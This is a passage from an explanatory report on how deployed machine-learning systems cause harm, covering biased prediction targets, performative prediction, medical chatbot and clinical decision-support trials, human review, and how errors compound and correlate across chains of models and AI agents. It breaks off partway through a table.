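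The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to mistrust and discrimination in the care itself. An accurate prediction of cost reproduces these differences in spending. To measure the consequences, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

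They then trained three models on the same data in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
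| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts its own target best, but all three predict the others reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them. The choice of model can nearly double the share of Black patients in the top group. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

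This is probably the easiest harm in this section for a model review to catch, because the target is a basic fact about any model and the remedy was to change it. But the reviewer also has to know what the score is for. An insurer could have used the same model to set aside enough money for next year's claims without this problem, because cost is the right target for that purpose.

The programme exists to help the patients who would gain most from it. Even a perfect measure of health would identify them only if they were also the patients with the greatest need. Health systems assume they are, but the financial aid experiment shows that such an assumption can be wrong.

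### Decisions that produce the next training data

The cost records in Obermeyer and colleagues' study resulted from decisions about whom to see, refer and treat. Past under-treatment lowered a patient's recorded costs, which lowered the patient's score and made extra care less likely. The study shows how earlier decisions enter a model's training data, but it examined only one version of the model, so it does not show the bias growing as the developer retrained it.

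Published accounts of the full loop tend to be hypothetical. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital with a scarce form of life support that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital denies them the treatment, and they die. Five years later the developer retrains the model on these deaths, and the prediction falls to 0%. If the technology has improved in the meantime, the hospital will not find out, because these patients no longer receive it. Courts have a related problem, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come to trial if released.

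Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply a general theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a bank charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate and thereby makes them more likely to default. Ordinary machine learning looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error on a fixed distribution of data. With performative predictions the distribution depends on the model, so they write it as D(θ) and define the performative risk as the error on the data that the model itself brings about:

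PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome and ℓ measures error. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data its use produces returns the same model.

"Performative Prediction" includes a coin example, adapted here. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and further retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Yet the forecast that minimises expected squared error is about 83%. It overstates the chance of heads, which is then only 77%, but it also pushes the coin further from 50%, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A developer who minimises error is therefore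 partly rewarded for making outcomes more predictable, whether or not they are better.

The radiotherapy hospital can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. The retrained model, which predicts 20% for fast tumours and 70% for slow ones, leads to the same treatment decisions and the same data, so it is stable. It is also optimal, with an average squared error of 0.185, compared with 0.225 for the original model when the hospital treated everyone. Any model that led the hospital to treat fast tumours again would have a higher error.

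Calibration on the outcomes that a model brings about does not rule out harm either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can satisfy a very strong form of this calibration and still have the highest possible performative risk.

Retraining may also never settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to one if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function and β measures how sharply its slope can change. A treatment threshold can violate this condition, because a small change in a prediction can switch a treatment on or off. Suppose a hospital trains its first model while treating no one, then treats patients whose predicted survival is below 30%. The model predicts 20% for patients with fast tumours, so the hospital treats them,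 and 40% survive. The retrained model predicts 40%, so the hospital stops treating them, survival falls back to 20%, and the cycle repeats with the next retraining.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would keep the model from learning its own effects, but it would leave less data to learn from. It would help the life-support patients little, because under a strict rule the model influenced every recent outcome in their group.

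### Tests that can detect the harm

Randomised trials can detect all of this directly. In a cluster trial, the organisers randomly choose which doctors or wards get the model and compare how patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, 55% of patients would survive without the model and 45% with it. A trial would need about 390 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more because patients on the same ward tend to be similar. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials can be expensive and take years, by which time the patients and the model may have changed.

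Researchers can sometimes evaluate a policy at lower cost by using an existing randomised trial of the treatment. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) explains that they can look at the patients whose random assignment happened to match the proposed policy. If an earlier trial had given radiotherapy to half of the 200 patients at random, the matching patients would be the 50 treated patients with slow tumours, of whom 35 survived, and the 50 untreated patients with fast tumours, of whom 10 survived. Their combined survival rate is 45%, compared with 55% among all the patients who received radiotherapy. The hospital could have rejected its policy before using it on anyone, although this method assumes that doctors would follow the policy exactly.

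Updates add a difficulty, because nobody can run a new trial for each version of a model. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use data from a trial of an old model to put limits on the effect of a new one. In a simulation based on court data, their method put the average outcome under a new risk score between 0.62 and 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. The true value was 0.73. An earlier method gave a range three times as wide.

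The method assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that the prediction does not change the true answer. These assumptions are plausible when a model reads an X-ray, but both fail in the radiotherapy example, where a patient correctly given a poor prognosis would have been better off with an incorrect one.

Developers can also build a model that predicts survival both with and without the treatment, which answers the doctor's question. To train this model on ordinary records, they need data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and they can rarely be sure they have it. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) offers practical methods for patients whose risk doctors assess repeatedly, but it still calls for careful validation of the assumptions. The radiotherapy hospital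 could not use its own records because it had treated everyone, so it had no data on untreated patients.

Cost-weighted metrics are much easier to calculate, and they catch some harms. The most common one in medicine is net benefit, which is the number of correct interventions minus the number of wrong ones multiplied by *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the probability above which intervening is worthwhile. At the benefits agency, a second look at a claim was worthwhile above a 5% chance of fraud. The agency's model made 800 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so the net benefit of using them to choose claims for a second look is 800 − 4,950/19, or about 540. Stopping a payment was worthwhile only above a 50% chance of fraud, so the net benefit of using the same flags to stop payments is 800 − 4,950, or −4,150, far worse than flagging no one.

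The same metric, net benefit, fails for radiotherapy. Suppose the hospital gives equal weight to the good of treating a patient who lives for six months and the harm of treating one who does not, so that the threshold is 50%. In its past data, treating everyone has a net benefit of 110 − 90 = 20, and treating only slow tumours has a net benefit of 70 − 30 = 40. Treating only slow tumours scores higher, even though 20 more people die under that policy. The calculation assumes that each patient's outcome is fixed, so it does not account for the patients who survive because they are treated. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* repeats a proof that decisions based on a calibrated model are not harmful on average, but "harmful" there refers to net benefit, and the hospital's policy passes that test.

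Some of these methods could fairly be called better model review. A reviewer can question the choice of target, ask for a model of treatment effects, or require the documentation to state how doctors treated the patients in the training data. *2-Step Agent* (2026) illustrates why that documentation matters. In one example, a perfectly rational decision-maker sees a perfectly calibrated prediction but is mistaken about how much treatment past patients received, and so misjudges the effect of the treatment and makes the worse choice. With the correct figure, the decision-maker would make the better choice from the same prediction.

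But a trial of the model in use tests a policy, so its result depends on more than the model. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital kept its model but reversed the rule, so that it treated only the fast tumours. As many patients would survive as when it treated everyone, and 100 patients with slow tumours would be spared the side effects. The model and its original validation results would be the same as under the policy that caused 20 extra deaths. The result also depends on whether doctors follow the policy. If they ignored the harmful rule and treated half of the fast-tumour patients, there would be 10 extra deaths instead of 20.

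## What happens when people act on a model's output?

In the radiotherapy example, doctors either followed the rule or ignored it, but real users also choose what to tell the model, interpret its answer, and weigh it against what they already believe. The same model can therefore help in one setting and not in another. Members of the public were no better at assessing symptoms with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, but clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors with a tool built on it.

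### Laypeople with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), tested whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them and what to do about it. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others drew up the lists of relevant conditions.

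The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups used a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
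| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer included a relevant condition | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the chatbots failed to name one in nearly two thirds of the cases the models could solve. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which would put its success rate at no more than about 48%.

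Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. Working alone, the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so reviewing the models alone could have revealed part of the problem.

Reviewing the models alone would also have been a poor way to choose between them. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The differences between the three groups of users were small.

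The first loss, from about 95% to 69%, came partly from what users told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the possible answers. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

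The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so about half or more of these users left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were relevant, so users chose among the suggestions barely better than chance.

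A small comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) may help explain this. Five physicians who rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions saw clear differences between the models, while ten laypeople rated all of them favourably. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate and complete.

### Exams and simulated patients

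Medical exam questions are a common test of a model's medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues collected 236 of them on the conditions in their scenarios and found that each model's exam score was largely uncorrelated with its users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. In an exam question, the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts and nobody has to act on the model's answer, so the score doesn't reflect mistakes users make at either step.

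Developers can also test a chatbot on simulated patients. The researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would handle well, and did not predict at all in which scenarios real people would name a relevant condition.

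A more capable model does not necessarily imitate people better. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested whether language models could predict where people click first in an interface and found that the newer GPT-5.2 had the same basic problems as GPT-4.1, even when it reasoned step by step.

The experiment had limits. Participants acted out the scenarios for £2.25 each, without the fear or pain that might make a real patient read more carefully. The same was true of the control group, so this does not easily explain why that group did better. The scenarios also covered common conditions, and a chatbot might be more useful for a rare one that people would not think of themselves.

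### Have newer models closed the gap?

All three models are now old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has phased out its model from the study and that its current models answer health questions much better. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

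Most of the evidence on newer models still comes from tests without users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and reported that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), that figure is based on only four of the cases. The second paper tested six leading models on the same 60 cases. Their advice was acceptable 81.8% of the time, and changing the question format moved that rate by about three points in either direction.

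According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that it designed ChatGPT Health for conversations with follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single message. This criticism of the test is fair, but only a test with real users could show whether the follow-up questions work. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. The newer GPT-5.5 gave the best answers, but all three models underestimated the urgency of some cases.

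Studies that observe users are much rarer. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed 96 articles on chatbots as a source of health information for the public, and found that most either judged the chatbot's output or relied on users' own reports. A few recent studies do involve real users:

- Google offered 5,960 American adults a randomised study of chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), users of a chatbot with a structured series of steps felt better prepared more often than users of a plain one. The structure may reduce the first loss, but the users reported how prepared and satisfied they felt, not whether they had reached the right conclusion.
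- Another Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group.
- A Chinese trial with a target of 6,360 laypeople compared DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with search engines. This is the closest to a repeat of Bean and colleagues' experiment, and it finished in July 2025. The registry record on Syfrah (2025), a website that lists trials, contains no results.

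Models have improved a great deal since 2024. But no published experiment appears to have compared a current model alone, laypeople using the same model, and a control group, so nobody knows whether the gap has narrowed.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Professionals know more than laypeople, but they also have to decide when to rely on a model's advice. Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. An organisation that simply urges its staff to trust the model more will probably reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

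*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects among 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers and cited sources from an AI assistant called CORA and could revise their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these and did not in 61 (under-reliance). In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 (over-reliance).

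Physicians over-relied on CORA more often when they thought a cited source supported its wrong answer. They kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed to have support may simply have been more plausible. Citations are supposed to help users check an answer, but a physician who misjudges one may trust a wrong answer more because of it.

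The study's counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored higher if they had copied all its answers. If they had always known whether to trust CORA or themselves when they disagreed, they would have reached 94%. Exam-style questions favour a model, and a physician at work can examine the patient. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses but physicians using it did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

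### The trial in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial there of AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o checks the clinician's notes during the visit. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can choose to read, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge the red warning but does not have to act on it.

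Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the trial covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. The tool also ran silently for the other clinicians, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

Under-reliance was the main problem at first. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, but in the first month, the share of visits that ended with one unresolved was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those who did not. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate then fell substantially.

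A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer in every 14. The effect was larger after the first month. The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts, because the share of their visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

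Korom and colleagues attribute the success to a capable model, a design that fits the clinicians' work, and the effort to get clinicians to use the tool. The design took many attempts. An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. While testing the new version, Penda found that clinicians ignored red alerts when there were too many, as can happen with sepsis alerts, and that without the green tick they waited in case an alert was coming. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because late advice is hard to use.

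This is good evidence that the tool and the coaching together reduced errors, but weaker evidence of how much the model contributed. Only clinicians with the tool received coaching on it, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the coaching. The physicians also judged errors from written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better note-taking. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

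Although the tasks differed, the contrast with Bean and colleagues' GPT-4o group is still informative. At Penda, trained clinicians wrote the notes the model received, which reduces the first loss, and read its advice, which reduces the second.

Other trials have also found benefits. *AI Consilium* cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with language models outperformed clinicians without them on several diagnostic measures, although the size of the effect varied and the risk of bias was substantial. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, mention a trial by Tao and colleagues in which a chatbot that took patients' histories before they saw a specialist shortened the consultations and improved coordination.

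### Human review as a safeguard

Organisations often respond to worries about a model by having a person approve its output, and some laws require human oversight. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how good the reviewer is and how good the model already is. Suppose that a share *q* of the model's outputs are right, that the reviewer corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones, and that the reviewer mistakenly overturns a share *s* of the right ones. Review raises accuracy only if

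*r*(1 − *q*) > *sq*

In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, so *r* was about 34%. Their answers were wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *s* was about 10%. The physicians therefore gave 36 fewer correct answers than they would have by copying CORA. The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. If a model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects a third of its errors can overturn only about one in 300 of its correct outputs without lowering overall accuracy. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much more serious than the ones it introduces.

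To catch an error, the reviewer needs knowledge or information that the model lacks. In 44 of the dermatology decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and none ended with the right answer. A caseworker at the benefits agency who sees a claimant's fraud score but not the file can do little except agree or guess. An explanation from the model may not be enough. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

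Reviewers also need enough time before the decision takes effect. The benefits agency's 5,750 flags take about 2,900 hours to review at half an hour each. With only 500 hours of staff time, caseworkers would have about five minutes per flag, and many would probably just approve the flags. Penda first considered running its check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write the notes during the visit.

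Finally, reviewers must be free to disagree with the model. Penda's clinicians could overrule any alert, but Penda also compared their rates of unresolved alerts. An alert counts as unresolved whether the clinician rightly overruled a bad alert or ignored a good one, and that classification is based on the model's own output. The comparison therefore pressured clinicians to follow the model. This was probably useful at Penda, where the alerts were mostly sound and safety reports showed no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. With a less accurate model, the same pressure would encourage over-reliance.

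Even a qualified reviewer with full authority may not be independent of the model. In an experiment with over 10,000 visits, Chen and colleagues randomly offered patients at a large Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings to any mention of medicines but recommended diagnostic tests freely. Physicians still made every prescribing decision, but offering access lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points from 87% and raised the share who had tests by 2.7 points from 23%, although only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it.

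These effects appeared mainly among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input, and were largely absent among those who emphasised their own authority. The researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, but could not establish whether patients were better off overall. Some of the prescriptions that physicians did not write may have been unnecessary, since antibiotics are known to be overused. If patients had used the chatbot at home, a hospital that reviewed only its own software would have had no reason to examine it.

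## How do errors spread through chains of software and AI agents?

A model's output can also affect a decision without anybody reading it. For example, the housing department might use the benefits agency's fraud score in its own software without telling the fraud team. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on the cost of maintaining software that contains machine learning, calls such a user an undeclared consumer. Engineers with a deadline use whatever signal is available, and they don't have to ask unless the model's owner restricts access. The owner cannot warn consumers it does not know about, so even an improvement to the model may cause problems in their systems.

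### An improvement that makes things worse

Suppose the fraud model ranks people well, but its scores are twice the true probability of fraud. The housing department has 1,000 applicants and has found by trial and error that checking an applicant's papers is worthwhile if the score is 40% or more.

| Applicants | True chance of fraud | Old score | Corrected score | Fraudulent applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
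| 100 | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| 200 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40 |
| 700 | 2% | 4% | 2% | 14 |

With the old scores, the housing department checks 300 people and finds 80 of the 94 fraudulent applications. The fraud team then notices that the scores are too high and halves them. The model is now perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is unchanged. But the department still uses 40% as its cut-off, so it checks only 100 people and finds 40 of the fraudulent applications. A reviewer of the model would see only an improvement. If the fraud team had known about the housing department, it could have told the department to lower the cut-off to 20%.

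The department might instead have trained a small model to correct the fraud score, and another team might have added a further correction on top. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. Halving the original scores would then introduce errors into every model built on them. A cascade can end in what they call an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. They recommend training the original model to handle the different cases, or accepting the extra work of building a separate one. For inputs that change over time, an owner can keep a frozen version available until the consumers have tested the new one, but the frozen version becomes outdated and somebody has to maintain both.

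The underlying problem is entanglement. A model learns how much to rely on each input given all the others, so a change in one input can change how much it should rely on the others. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Programs can affect each other even if they share no data. For example, when two investment companies use trading models, each model responds to market prices that the other helps to move.

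The paper draws on Google's experience and does not measure how often any of this happens. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, classes the paper as a conceptual essay but still treats undeclared consumers as a systemic risk. These consumers are hard to count because a survey of model owners would miss them.

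Improving one model can worsen the results of other models that use its output, even after those models are retrained. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports experimental evidence of this in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and other models use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers switched to a distance model with a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. One type of detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians.

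The new distance model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate farther away, where most of the cars were. The result for pedestrians is more surprising, because the test counted only those within 20 metres. The detector had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier data on distant ones probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. The losses for cars were only about one point, and a second type of pedestrian detector did no worse on the same measure. Better distances do help in general, since the car detector scored 68.1 with perfect ones, but the average error didn't show which distances had improved.

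### The arithmetic of a chain

AI agents often work in long chains of steps. An agent at the benefits agency might read a claim, look up the claimant's records, extract the income figures, compare them with the rules and draft a decision. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happens in the others, and that any error ruins the result. The chance of success is then *p*ⁿ. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed about 60% of the time. If a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to about 90%. For a check that corrects a share *c* of the errors, the formula is

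chance of success = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to show that a chain's chance of success falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the reliability of each step. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising reliability from 95% to 99% therefore makes the feasible chain about five times as long, though the gain can look minor on a test of single steps.

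The 90% figure holds only if the check corrects the errors it catches. In *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), language models reviewed their own answers or debated with copies of themselves, mostly on hard maths and science questions. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was also wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the test. This is partly because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be the ones it cannot answer. The models were also fairly old and mostly worked without extended reasoning. A check that brings in new information, for example by running the code or looking up the original record, should do better.

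Many errors also don't matter. If the agent misspells the claimant's street in its notes, the decision will probably be the same. The table shows how much these assumptions affect the ten-step chain.

| Ten steps, each 95% reliable | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No check, every error matters | 60% |
| No check, half of the errors are harmless | 78% |
| Check notices 80% of errors, but two thirds of its replacements are wrong | 69% |
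| Check notices and corrects 80% of errors | 90% |

The timing of a check also matters. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a 2026 study of language models that pass financial figures along a chain, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. By the later stages, a wrong figure may have become part of a plausible analysis. A single review at the end is therefore a poor substitute for checks at earlier stages.

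Errors can make further errors more likely, too. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The models made more mistakes in later additions, even though the researchers did not count a wrong starting total as a mistake in the addition that followed. Larger models had the same weakness, but versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

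Real failures also tend to cluster. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It describes a simulation in which agents ran a vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but in some runs every model lost track of what it was doing and rarely recovered. The average reliability of each step would not reveal this pattern.

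### Shared mistakes

A chain can get more cases right when its steps fail on the same ones. In a chain of ten steps that each fail on 5% of claims, all ten might fail only on the one claim in 20 that is illegible, and 95% of claims would still come out right. If no two steps fail on the same claim, the failures affect 10 × 5% = 50% of claims. The steps' test scores are therefore consistent with any success rate between 50% and 95%, even if those scores hold in use, every error makes the final result wrong and no error is corrected.

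Checks and votes catch fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all err on the same questions, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single model.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. By the paper's estimate, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of Colombian law. A vote among them was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the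 models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed when every answer is wrong. All 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2% of open-ended maths problems. A statistical model that allowed for correlated errors had predicted 2.3%.

Buying models from different suppliers may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors. Still, some variety helps. *The Horizon Gap* cites a study in which three different AI monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of the same one.

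Sculley and colleagues warned in 2015 that improving one model in a group can make the group less accurate. Suppose three models answer ten questions by majority vote. Model A is wrong on questions 1, 2 and 3, model B on 4 and 5, and model C on 6 and 7. The majority is right on all ten because no two models are wrong on the same question. A new version of A is wrong only on questions 4 and 6, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But B is also wrong on question 4 and C on question 6, so the accuracy of the majority vote falls from 100% to 80%.

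### When an agent gives up a right answer

An agent that receives a wrong message may still have the evidence to correct it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested how often agents use that evidence. They gave an agent a question and the material needed to answer it, with or without a message from another agent that had already tried the question. They tested five models as the receiving agent on five benchmarks.

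Correct messages helped the receiving agent. But after seeing the message, it gave wrong answers to 297 (11%) of the 2,667 questions it could answer correctly on its own. For one combination of model and benchmark, the figure was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these errors, and in 77 the agent had adopted the wrong answer in the message.

Labelling the message as unverified output from a tool did not make the agents harder to mislead, nor did telling them to give priority to their own evidence or letting them answer before they saw the message. Removing wrong messages raised accuracy by 10.9 points on a database task, but removing correct messages lowered it by more than 20 points. A filter would therefore have to be right in about 66% of its removals on the database task, and 94% on one of the question-answering tasks, to avoid lowering accuracy overall.

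The result resembles over-reliance by human users, but a person who doubts a chatbot can usually ask someone else. In an automated chain, the agent's answer goes straight to the next step.

### Independent agents and central coordination

How an organisation connects its agents also affects what happens to errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they published in December 2025 and later revised, compared five arrangements:

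- a single agent
- several independent agents, whose outputs a program joins together without comparing them
- agents that work under a central coordinator
- agents that debate with one another
- a hybrid with both a coordinator and discussion among the agents

The study tested these arrangements on six benchmarks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. Every arrangement used the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

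Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. The researchers estimated these factors from traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did. The factors reflect the extra work that resulted from failures of coordination, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong results.

Task-level amplification is the share of tasks that a group of agents gets wrong, divided by the share that a single agent gets wrong. The table gives average success rates, some calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

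| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
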